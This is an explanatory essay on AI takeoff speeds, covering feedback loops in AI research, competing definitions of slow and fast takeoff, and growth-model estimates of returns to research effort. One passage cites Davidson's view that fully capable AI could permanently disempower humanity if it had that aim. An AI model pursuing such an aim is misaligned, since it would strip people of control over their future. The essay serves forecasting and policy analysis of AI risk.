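# Feedback loops in AI research and the length of an AI takeoff

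## How AI research is done and how AI came to take part in it

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from doing part of the work of AI research to doing all of it, and then to far surpassing human researchers. The idea depends on a feedback loop. Companies that develop AI already use their models to write code and run experiments, and a better model can do more of that work, which may bring the next model sooner. Researchers disagree about whether this loop would speed up progress a little or enormously, and about how long a takeoff would last. The length of a takeoff is the calendar time between two stated points. The simplest choice is to measure from partial automation, when AI can do some stated share of AI research, to full automation, when it can do every task in AI research at least as well and as cheaply as people. A takeoff of ten years would give governments time to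 pass laws and researchers time to test safeguards, while one of a few months would leave little time for either.

### From an idea to a finished model

Most leading AI systems today are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment. To make a new one, researchers start with ideas about what to change, such as the model's internal structure (its architecture), the procedure that adjusts it during training, or the mixture of text it learns from. They test an idea on small models first. They might train two on the same data, with the change in only one, and compare the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its data. If the changed model does better, they repeat the comparison with larger models, because improvements can disappear at larger sizes. Meanwhile, engineers write the code that spreads training over thousands of chips,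 and other staff collect, filter and increasingly generate the data.

The changes that survive go into one large training run, which can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The run produces a general predictor of text, which developers then train further to make it useful. They show it examples of good answers. They also give it problems in mathematics or programming, let it make many attempts, and reinforce whatever led to a correct one. They then test the model for ability and safety, and the weaknesses they find lead to the next round of ideas. In practice the stages overlap, and a company can improve the same model several times through further training without starting another large run.

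People supply the ideas for AI research, much of the code, and the judgment about which results to trust. Research also needs computing power, or compute, which has three uses: testing ideas (experimental compute), training the final model (training compute), and running finished models (inference compute). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by You (2025) that only about 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments, which here include all training that did not directly shape a public product.

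Inference compute limits how many copies of an AI system can work on a research problem at once, and for how long. Outsiders know very little about how much of it laboratories use in this way. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, but that share could still be modest if it started close to zero. The remaining input is data, which includes text from the internet, demonstrations by experts, and problems whose answers a computer can check. To measure the labour and experiments behind new methods with a single number, economists combine people, AI labour and experimental compute into a quantity called research effort.

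### Measuring progress and its causes

Much research effort goes into getting more out of the same chips. Algorithmic efficiency measures this progress as the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better methods cut the computing power needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. A training job that would have needed 700 chips for a day in 2019 would need only one of those same chips for a day in 2026. Efficiency therefore improved by a factor of roughly 2.5 a year.

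Matching a small, old model is only one way to measure efficiency gains, and estimates based on other measures vary a good deal. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate a gain of 3 times a year in the main training run. For the whole process, including further training, Whitfill and colleagues (2025) estimate 3.5 times a year and Ho (2026) estimates 10. Over three years, a gain of 3 times a year compounds to 27-fold, and a gain of 10 times a year compounds to 1,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) find slower gains for small models than for the largest ones. If they are right, no single figure describes progress at every scale.

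A laboratory can use more efficient algorithms to train an equally good model on fewer chips or a better model on the same chips. Tripling algorithmic efficiency has roughly the same effect as tripling the number of chips in the training run, so a feedback loop can exist in software even if the stock of chips never grows.

Economists measure how strongly an input affects an output by its elasticity, which is the percentage change in the output when that input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay fixed. Suppose the elasticity of algorithmic progress with respect to the number of researchers is 0.5, a figure invented for illustration. Then 1% more researchers, sharing the same chips, would produce 0.5% more progress per year. Doubling the number of researchers would produce about 41% more, because 2 to the power 0.5 is about 1.41.

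Elasticities multiply along a chain of effects, which makes them useful for analyzing feedback loops. If a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency makes models 0.8% more capable, and models that are 1% more capable speed up the discovery of further gains by 0.5%, then a 1% gain in efficiency speeds up discovery by 0.4%. These elasticities can change. If ten teams are already waiting for the same chips, an eleventh adds less than the first did, and the elasticity falls.

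### How AI entered the process

For most of the field's history, people carried out every step of AI research. The early exceptions were narrow. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) mentions that researchers used AI in 2016 to find better procedures for training neural networks, and in 2022 to find a more efficient way of multiplying matrices, a basic operation in such networks. In both cases people chose the problem and built a system to solve it.

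Language models changed this because one system could help with many different tasks. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the research literature, uses a rough chronology from the AI company Anthropic. According to it, people wrote all the code until 2023, then began to take suggestions from chatbots, and later handed whole programming tasks to agents, which are AI systems that can run programs and act on the results over many steps. By 2026 some agents were delegating work to other agents, and AI systems were writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved. The last stage, in which agents design and train their own successors, had not begun.

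AI can contribute to its own development through three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and training methods, which yields better or cheaper AI researchers on the same chips. In the chip design loop, AI helps design better chips, on which developers can train and run better AI. In the chip production loop, AI helps manufacture more chips, or earns the money that pays for them. Chan and colleagues point out that the software loop can run fastest, because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately, whereas better hardware typically requires years of manufacturing and construction.

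### The argument for an explosion

The idea of such a loop long predates the systems that now take part in it. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned, so the machine could design machines better than itself. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

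Good's argument is weakest in its claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He showed that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one and, as Ord notes, left it implicit that the process can repeat. But repetition does not guarantee an explosion, because the steps might become smaller or take longer as the easier improvements run out.

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, traces an early argument about hardware to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that AI systems running on those computers take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and an unlimited number of doublings fits into four years. This result depends on each doubling needing the same amount of work.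 If each needs twice as much work as the one before, the work grows as fast as the researchers' speed, and every doubling takes two years.

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers made the missing assumption an explicit premise. His "proportionality thesis" holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems (quoted in Cunningham, 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Chalmers also listed ways the process might fail, including diminishing returns and an upper limit to intelligence. His premise makes the last step of Good's argument a claim about the size of an effect, which can be true for one range of capability and false for another.

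The process is usually called "recursive self-improvement", a term of uncertain origin that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, had popularised by the 2000s. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), he meant self-improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, rather than its performance on some task. A chess program that learns to play better chess does not qualify, since skill at chess does not help it write chess programs. In the December 2008 post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky argued that such a process should either stall or run away, and that steady progress at a human pace was extremely unlikely. He used "FOOM" for the runaway case, a local jump in capability over weeks or hours.

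He wrote this during a long exchange of blog posts with the economist Robin Hanson, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson replied that people had always used tools to improve other tools, and that bursts of mutual improvement usually ran out quickly. His main example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team developed the computer mouse and working hypertext in the 1960s. The team explicitly aimed to build tools that would help it build better tools, but it did not become radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson thought useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

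In his 2011 summary, *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson wrote that the disagreement was about how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are. A single project could pull ahead of everybody else by finding one of a few big insights, but such a sudden lead is less likely if progress consists of many small ones. Even then, takeoff could be fast, because a very large AI workforce might find many small insights quickly. Hanson also expected AI to begin with software copies of human brains, which now looks improbable. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how the AI researcher Paul Christiano took up the case for gradual change, which he restated and extended in 2018.

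### What people now mean by recursive self-improvement

Yudkowsky's phrase has since acquired several meanings, which Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill distinguish in a research note for METR, an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI. Some people use it for any feedback in which a model's abilities help improve models. Others use it only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and still others only for AI that improves itself with no human help.

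Ord uses the term "recursive self-improvement" most broadly, including cases in which people still do almost all the work and cases in which the gains soon fade. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, uses it most narrowly, for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Recursive self-improvement is already under way in Ord's sense, which is compatible with Anthropic's statement that "We are not there yet". Usage varies even within Anthropic. Jack Clark, a co-author of that essay, distinguished in the same month between a "maximalist" version, in which AI designs its own successor, and a "prosaic" one, in which AI laboratories' productivity gains compound.

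The word "self" can also mislead, because it suggests a program rewriting its own code, whereas the current process mostly consists of AI systems helping to build newer ones. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the word in a purely structural sense, to mean that the whole process of AI development improves itself, whichever system does the work.

Cunningham and Whitfill decided to stop using the term in a technical sense and to ask instead how strong the feedback is, which is the better question for forecasting a takeoff. Almost every technology has some feedback. Better chips, for instance, run better software for designing chips. A forecaster can therefore infer little about the speed of progress from the existence of a loop. Full autonomy is informative in a different way, but a forecaster who waited for it would miss any acceleration that happened while people still did part of the work.

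### Three events that need not come together

Full automation refers to what AI is able to do. Cunningham and colleagues call this "R&D automatability" and define it as the point at which AI can autonomously make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost. A company could pass that point and still employ human researchers because the law required it or because it was slow to reorganise.

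Acceleration is self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up even though the numbers of human researchers and chips do not grow. Full automation of AI research does not guarantee this, since the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than the AI workforce. Self-sustaining acceleration could also begin before full automation, if AI helped enough with the tasks it could do.

Chan and colleagues use the term "intelligence explosion" to mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues use a stricter, mathematical definition, in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Ord, who studies equations with that property, doubts that anybody in the field expects this to happen literally, because something would stop the real process first. The looser definition is therefore easier to apply to actual events. A self-sustaining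 acceleration could fail to meet the looser definition if the pace of progress rose by a tenth each year and then levelled off. A single jump in speed could meet it without any self-sustaining acceleration. For example, if automation made research ten times faster all at once and the pace then stayed constant, five years of progress at the old rate would take six months.

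## No takeoff, gradual or sudden: what the labels mean and why to forecast a length instead

An observer could tell three scenarios apart by how fast AI improves, without knowing the causes. If there is no takeoff, the pace never rises much, or it rises for a while and then falls back. In a gradual takeoff, the pace rises over years, and people use several generations of intermediate systems. In a sudden takeoff, the pace rises so fast that in months or less AI goes from doing part of AI research to doing all of it, and people outside the laboratories hardly have time to use the systems in between.

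"No takeoff" could describe a world in which AI writes nearly all the code. New ideas could become harder to find as fast as AI sped up the work, so that each year brought roughly as much progress as the last. Chan and colleagues point out that progress could fade even after full automation. The pace of progress is therefore a better sign of a takeoff than the amount of work AI does. If algorithmic efficiency began to improve as much in five weeks as it now does in a year, the pace would have risen tenfold.

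These descriptions are imprecise. A takeoff that lasts eighteen months is rather long to call sudden and rather short to call gradual. Several writers have tried to define the terms more precisely, but they measured different things and often used the same words for them.

### Bostrom's durations and Christiano's doublings

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He measured from when a machine reaches human-level intelligence to when it becomes superintelligent. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes to days. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely but did not rule out a slow one.

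His reasoning partly concerned "crossover", the point after which a system's own work drives most of its further improvement. The reading-group summary uses Google to show how far an ordinary company is from that point. Suppose Google made its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours searching. The improvement would save them 0.05% of their time, so the next one would arrive only 1.0005 times as fast. Crossover is hard to locate, even though it is easy to define. Human-level intelligence is just as hard to locate, because a machine might surpass every mathematician and still be unable to run a laboratory. Daniel Kokotajlo, in a note for the research group AI Impacts, remarked that the criteria for whether a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous.

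In 2018, Paul Christiano proposed a test based on world output, the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year, which avoids judgments about intelligence. By his definition, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At the recent growth rate of about 3% a year, a doubling takes about 24 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would transform the economy. It counts as slow because AI has a large effect for some years before it has an enormous one.

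Almost all of economic history passes as slow by this test. Kokotajlo checked estimates of world output going back to prehistory and found only two apparent exceptions, both before 3000 BC. In the clearer case, output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled within 4,000 years. The Industrial Revolution also passes as slow. The *Takeoff speeds report* by Tom Davidson, a researcher who models AI takeoffs, gives figures in which the doubling time fell from 223 years to 83 and then to 33, each time by a factor of less than three. Christiano's "slow" describes a sequence of moderate steps, which can be centuries or months long.

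### Why a "slow" takeoff can be quick

A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense could take only five years, with world output doubling over the first four and doubling again in the fifth. Bostrom would call a takeoff of that length moderate. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this kind of change to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous at every point but too steep to ski.

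A slow takeoff could also end sooner than a fast one. Suppose full automation requires ten more years of research at today's pace. If AI doesn't help researchers until the very end, full automation arrives in ten years and the takeoff is almost instantaneous. If AI becomes useful halfway and doubles the pace from then on, the remaining five years of work take two and a half. The takeoff then lasts longer, but full automation arrives after seven and a half years.

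LessWrong contributor Raemon makes this argument in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*. Davidson agrees, provided that human-level AI takes the same computing power to train in both cases. Raemon worries that a policymaker who hears "slow takeoff" will probably conclude that there is plenty of time, and suggests "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", instead.

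Those words are better, but they still leave out how long a takeoff lasts. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* describes a similar change of vocabulary, from fast and slow progress to discontinuous and continuous progress. A discontinuity is a large leap in performance, perhaps from a single insight. A takeoff with continuous progress could be over in two months, and one with a discontinuity could take another ten years after the leap. "Hard takeoff" is even more ambiguous, because some people use it only for a sudden change and others also mean that a single project leaps ahead of everybody else, as in Yudkowsky's FOOM. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* notes that the terms in this debate can mean "entirely different things" depending on who uses them.

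Another problem with Christiano's test is that it measures the economy, where a takeoff in AI research might barely show at first. Davidson distinguishes how fast AI's capabilities grow from how fast its effects do. If regulation kept very capable AI out of most industries and governments relaxed the rules over decades, capabilities would take off quickly and the economy slowly. The reverse could happen if companies adopted advanced systems much faster than earlier ones. Physical limits can also hold back the economy. In the growth model Davidson uses, unlimited cognitive labour raises world output only about fourfold as long as technology and the stock of buildings and machines stay fixed.

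The same distinction matters when people use economic data as evidence. A reply in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Heretical Thoughts on AI* points out that reasons to expect little economic effect from AI count against a slow takeoff that shows up in the economy, but do not make a discontinuous takeoff more likely. A slow takeoff could also have little economic effect.

### An interval between two stated points

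The alternative is to define a start and an end and forecast the time between them. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them. Cognitive tasks are those a person could do remotely or does with the brain, so they include a plumber diagnosing a leak but not turning the wrench. Davidson weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020.

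"Readily automate" has two conditions. First, organisations must be able to make the necessary changes profitably, and within a year if they prioritise them. A demonstration does not count if a company would need three years to reorganise around it. Second, there must be enough computing power to run the AI in place of everyone who does the task. If AI could perform half of all tasks but the world's chips could run only one copy, AI would not have automated half of them.

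Davidson admits that starting at 20% is "fairly arbitrary", but he gives reasons for it. AI could pass 5% through a few isolated successes, such as automated driving. By 50%, it might already be transforming the world, so measuring from there would start too late. He estimates that AI able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, a fifth of the roughly $50 trillion that people earn from an output of $100 trillion. At the endpoint, AI could replace all human cognitive work, and Davidson thinks it could very likely disempower humanity permanently if it had that aim.

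Bostrom starts measuring takeoff at roughly the point where Davidson stops. Davidson chose the earlier period because he thinks the more important disagreement is about how quickly AI will go from being hugely useful to matching people. Two forecasters could agree about every event and still report very different lengths because they measured different periods.

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, use an interval that overlaps only partly with Davidson's. It starts with a "superhuman coder". Using 5% of its computing budget, a company could run thirty times as many copies of this system as it has human researchers, and each copy would complete coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best coder. The interval ends at artificial superintelligence, a system that exceeds the best human professional at every cognitive task by twice the margin between the best and the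 median. Full automation of AI research falls within this interval, possibly at the very beginning, since they give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder can already do all or nearly all of a top researcher's job.

Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) defines the transition by elasticities instead of tasks. The transition begins when 1% more AI labour speeds up progress a tenth as much as 1% more human labour does, and ends when it speeds up progress nine tenths as much. This has the advantage of measuring what AI contributes to progress, whatever tasks it does. But the definition does not quite fit Forethought's description of the end as a time when AI does almost all the work, because 1% more human labour would still speed up progress slightly more than 1% more AI labour.

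| Who chose the endpoints | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Human-level machine intelligence | Superintelligence |
| Davidson | AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could automate 100% |
| Forethought | Extra AI labour adds a tenth as much as extra human labour | Extra AI labour adds nine tenths as much |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Superhuman coder | Artificial superintelligence |

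Even a small change to the endpoints can change the length noticeably. Davidson ran the same simulation for tasks in the whole economy, where the median length was 2.9 years, and for tasks in AI software and hardware research, where it was 4.3 years. The research interval is longer because research may be easier to automate and so reach 20% automation earlier. An interval that starts and ends with research tasks is the natural choice for the feedback loop in AI research, but its length should not be treated as a rival estimate to a figure for the whole economy.

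### What a length is good for

A forecast of takeoff length in years can be compared with the time that other things take. Suppose a government needs two years to pass and implement a law, and a forecaster gives a 30% chance that the interval from partial to full automation will last less than two years. If the government starts work when partial automation arrives, then by that forecast there is a 30% chance that full automation will arrive before the law takes effect. The government could not calculate that chance if the forecaster had said only that a gradual takeoff was likely.

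Calendar time matters most for work that AI cannot speed up much. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI might speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people must make vaccines and give them to patients one by one. In cybersecurity, by contrast, attack and defence could speed up together, and a short takeoff might leave defenders no worse off.

Rivals are another reason to care about length. If a company is nine months behind the leader and the leader's takeoff lasts six months, the leader finishes before the rival's takeoff begins. If the leader's takeoff lasts four years, the rival has spent more than three years with partly automated research by the time the leader finishes. For this sort of reason, Davidson expects a faster takeoff to leave fewer important competitors. He also expects it to leave less time for safety research on systems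 that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous, which he thinks would be particularly valuable.

People can also score a forecast of length. If a forecaster gives an 80% range of one to six years and the interval is nine years, the forecast has missed. A forecaster who predicted a "slow" takeoff could defend it after almost any outcome by choosing a convenient definition. Christiano's test can be scored too, and more easily than a length, because national accounts make world output easier to observe than the share of tasks AI could automate.

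It is weaker in another way, because a small change in the facts can switch the label from slow to fast. A comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows this with a simple model in which world output is the sum of AI output and human output, and human output grows by 3% a year. If AI output triples every year, world output first doubles within a year when AI produces about as much as people do. World output has grown by a factor of about 2.2 over the preceding four years, so the takeoff counts as slow. If AI output quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling comes when AI produces about half as much as people do. Growth over the preceding four years is then only a factor of about 1.7, so the takeoff counts as fast. But the time AI takes to go from 1% to 100% of human output falls only from about 4.3 years to 3.4.

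The commenter put the chance of a fast takeoff by Christiano's test at 40–50%, with almost all of it in worlds close to the test's boundary. The estimate therefore mostly reflects uncertainty about which side of the boundary one fairly specific future would fall on, rather than uncertainty between two very different futures. Whether that future counts as fast could also depend on how statisticians value AI research relative to other work. A forecast of the takeoff's length would have moved by only a few months.

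Finally, a forecaster can calculate a length from parts that other people can check. Davidson's simplest method divides a distance by a speed. In one of his illustrations, human-level AI needs a million times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) as some weaker system. Spending on training grows at a continuous rate of 30% a year, and hardware and algorithms each improve at 40%, so effective compute grows at 110%. At that rate, a millionfold increase takes about 13 years. A critic who thinks 13 years is too long has to say whether the distance is too large or the speed too low, which is more useful than arguing about the word "slow".

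### What one number leaves out

All this assumes that somebody can tell when the interval starts, which nobody can currently do with much confidence. Davidson concedes that his measures are mostly "not straightforwardly measurable" and might be concepts from a growth model with no firm counterpart in reality. The economy has no fixed list of tasks, and AI will help create new ones. A few companies hold most of the relevant data on AI research, and Chan and colleagues call the companies' voluntary reporting incomplete and uneven.

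Anthropic's figures show how much the start date depends on the choice of measure. AI's share of the company's approved code rose from the low single digits in January 2025 to more than 80% by May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. A forecaster who put the start at 20% could therefore pick dates a year or more apart, depending on the measure, which is a serious difference if the whole interval lasts only a few years. Neither measure matches Davidson's definition, which concerns what AI could do and weights tasks by their value.

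This objection is strong, but it also applies to the labels, because people cannot tell whether a takeoff is gradual or sudden without some idea of when it began. Forecasters should state the measure along with the endpoints, and use more than one measure. Davidson's report suggests several, including the time from AI doubling people's cognitive output to AI multiplying it by ten. Those endpoints measure uplift, the factor by which AI raises researchers' output, and a forecaster could use them even if a few tasks were never automated.

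Takeoffs of the same length can also follow different paths from start to end. The table compares two hypothetical takeoffs that each take four years to go from AI that can do 20% of AI research to AI that can do all of it. One unit of progress is the amount made in one year of research before the takeoff.

| Year of the takeoff | Steady path: share automated by year's end | Steady path: progress during the year | Late path: share automated by year's end | Late path: progress during the year |
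|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 2 | 25% | 1 |
| 2 | 60% | 3 | 30% | 1 |
| 3 | 80% | 4 | 35% | 1 |
| 4 | 100% | 5 | 100% | 11 |

Both takeoffs have the same length and bring 14 years' worth of progress. An observer would see a gradual takeoff on the steady path, but three ordinary years and then a year of sudden progress on the late path. Suppose a law requires extra safety tests once AI can do half of AI research. If AI's share of the research rises evenly within each year, regulators would have two and a half years from then until full automation on the steady path, but only about nine months on the late path.

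A forecaster can deal with much of this by adding a point in the middle. On the steady path, going from 20% to 50% takes 1.5 years and going from 50% to 100% takes 2.5. On the late path, the same intervals take 3.2 years and 0.8. People could also score the forecast for the first interval before the takeoff was over, when the result might still be useful. But the times alone do not show how fast progress has become. Forethought notes that, whatever the endpoints, the pace might double during the transition or increase a hundredfold. It treats any later acceleration, the peak rate and the eventual plateau as separate questions.

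A forecast of length also doesn't cover a takeoff that never finishes. Davidson's results are conditional on full automation by 2100, so a complete forecast needs a separate probability that this happens. And AI could go from 20% to 100% without the pace of progress rising much. The interval would then have a length even though no takeoff, as defined at the start of this section, had occurred.

The start date matters too, since a four-year takeoff that begins in 2040 leaves much more time to prepare than one that begins in 2027. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* accepts that a later start is better, all else equal, but argues that a slow, continuous takeoff is more likely if human-level AI arrives early. Davidson's model gives the opposite result when the uncertainty is about how hard human-level AI is to build, because the easier it is, the sooner it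 arrives and the shorter the takeoff. If the difficulty is fixed and the uncertainty is about how much early systems help researchers, an earlier arrival goes with a longer takeoff, as in the ten-year example above. A forecaster therefore cannot estimate the date and the length independently.

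## When the software loop speeds itself up: diminishing returns against a growing AI workforce

If AI can do every task in AI research and the number of chips stays fixed, each improvement in software expands the AI workforce. But it also uses up an idea, and the ideas that remain are usually harder to find. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is larger.

The AI workforce could be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate its size by counting tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model produces. OpenAI alone has enough inference compute to produce roughly 10 trillion tokens a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If 500,000 tokens is a day's work for one researcher, OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues think the true number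 could be ten times higher or lower.

This estimate assumes that an expert-level AI system costs about as much to run as today's models. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson point out in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that such a system could cost far more at first. If AI had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do only as much work as a few thousand experts.

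Whatever its initial size, the workforce grows as software improves. In Eth and Davidson's toy model, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can therefore run two AI researchers. If each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the one before, the next doubling needs six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The one after that needs 18, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

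If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, progress speeds up instead. The doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months. Progress speeds up whenever each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last, because the number of researchers doubles each time.

### From the Jones equation to a condition for acceleration

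Economists describe the same two effects with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain economic growth. Applied to AI research, it is:

rate of progress = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour, and the rate of progress is how much A rises per unit of time. The constant δ (delta) sets how productive researchers are.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in the same time. If λ is 0.6, they make only about 1.5 times as much, because some of them work on the same idea or spend time coordinating. Economists call this the "stepping on toes" effect.

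The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides of the equation by A, which turns the rate of progress into a growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

If β were zero, a team of fixed size would improve software by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, each doubling takes the same team about 1.4 times as long as the one before. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

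In Jones's model, a fixed number of researchers cannot keep technology growing at a steady rate. Growth stays steady only if the number of researchers keeps rising, as it did during the twentieth century. Full automation changes where the extra researchers come from. If C is the number of chips, the amount of AI labour is L = C × A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Putting this into the equation gives:

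rate of progress = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Since the number of chips is fixed, δ × C^λ is a constant. Dividing by A again gives:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r. If r is greater than 1, progress accelerates, with each doubling of software efficiency taking less time than the one before. If r is less than 1, each doubling takes more time. If r equals 1, efficiency grows exponentially.

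The ratio is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort, the total person-years of work so far, doubles. If the number of researchers doubles at regular intervals, and cumulative effort with it, the growth rate of A stays constant only if the gain from extra researchers, L^λ, exactly offsets the growing difficulty, A^β. That happens when A doubles λ/β times for each doubling of L. Researchers can therefore estimate r, before any research is automated, by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort.

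Ord uses r for the whole exponent 1+λ−β rather than the ratio λ/β. Both cross 1 when λ equals β, but otherwise they differ unless β is 1. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the ratio is 1.2 and Ord's r is 1.1.

The equation L = C × A is exactly right if A measures how efficiently a company can run a given model. If A instead measures how efficiently a company can train a model of given ability, a higher A brings better AI researchers rather than more of them. The equation then holds only if effective labour rises in proportion to training efficiency, an assumption Chan and colleagues call "potentially questionable". Ord says a model of efficiency alone describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards such a model as a rough lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

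The same kind of loop has accelerated before. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, use the example of world population. More people can farm more land and think of better ways to farm it. The population took 1,100 years to double from 200 million to 400 million, 140 years to go from 800 million to 1.6 billion, and only 60 to double again. Davidson and colleagues expect every such loop to stop accelerating eventually, for example when it approaches a physical limit.

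### How much the threshold matters for length

Values of r just above and just below 1 can imply takeoffs of fairly similar length, even though they carry opposite labels. The following example uses the Jones equation for illustration and is not a published forecast. Let β be 0.5, and let T be the time the first doubling of efficiency takes after full automation. Each doubling then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

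| r | λ | Time for the tenth doubling | Total time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.54T | 7.5T |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | T | 10T |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.87T | 13.9T |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient. By that point, an explosion is beginning if r = 1.2 and progress is already fading if r = 0.8, yet the total time differs by less than a factor of two. A forecaster who lowered r from 1.2 to 0.8 would therefore need to change the predicted length of the takeoff only moderately.

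The difference grows with β and with the number of doublings. With β at 0.8, ten doublings take 6.4T at r = 1.2 and 17.3T at r = 0.8, a factor of 2.7. With β at 0.5, twenty doublings take 11.2T and 41.8T, a factor of 3.7. With β still at 0.5, the equation gives a total of about 15T for infinitely many doublings at r = 1.2, whereas at r = 0.8 each doubling takes longer than the last. So r affects how far AI gets more than how soon it makes its early gains.

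The length of the first doubling, T, can matter just as much as r. Eth and Davidson put the current doubling time at about six months and guess that full automation would shorten it to "a month or two". Raising T from one month to two doubles every total in the table, a slightly larger effect than changing r from 0.8 to 1.2.

Progress can be fast even while it is slowing down. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r = 0.7 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Efficiency still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year, which they consider roughly comparable to the current yearly gain from software and hardware combined. If r were 3 instead, the four doublings after the first would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

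An r of exactly 1 would be an unlikely coincidence, but Eth and Davidson suggest that people could hold progress near a steady exponential rate. They might tighten restrictions when AI seemed to advance too fast and relax them when it seemed slow, much as governments imposed and lifted lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic.

All of these lengths are measured from full automation, so they cover only the later part of a takeoff. Before that point, duplicated effort and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas also slow research, and the loop is weaker because people still do some of the tasks.

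### Estimates of r from past research

Tadepalli's estimate shows most directly how researchers calculate r from past progress. He measures the growth of research effort by the number of staff at leading AI laboratories, which has risen at a continuous rate of about 86% a year since late 2022. For the growth of efficiency, he combines four estimates into a continuous rate of 92% a year. The main one is the fall in the computing power needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Dividing 92 by 86 gives an r of 1.07. When he repeats the calculation with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges, r exceeds 1 in 56% of cases.

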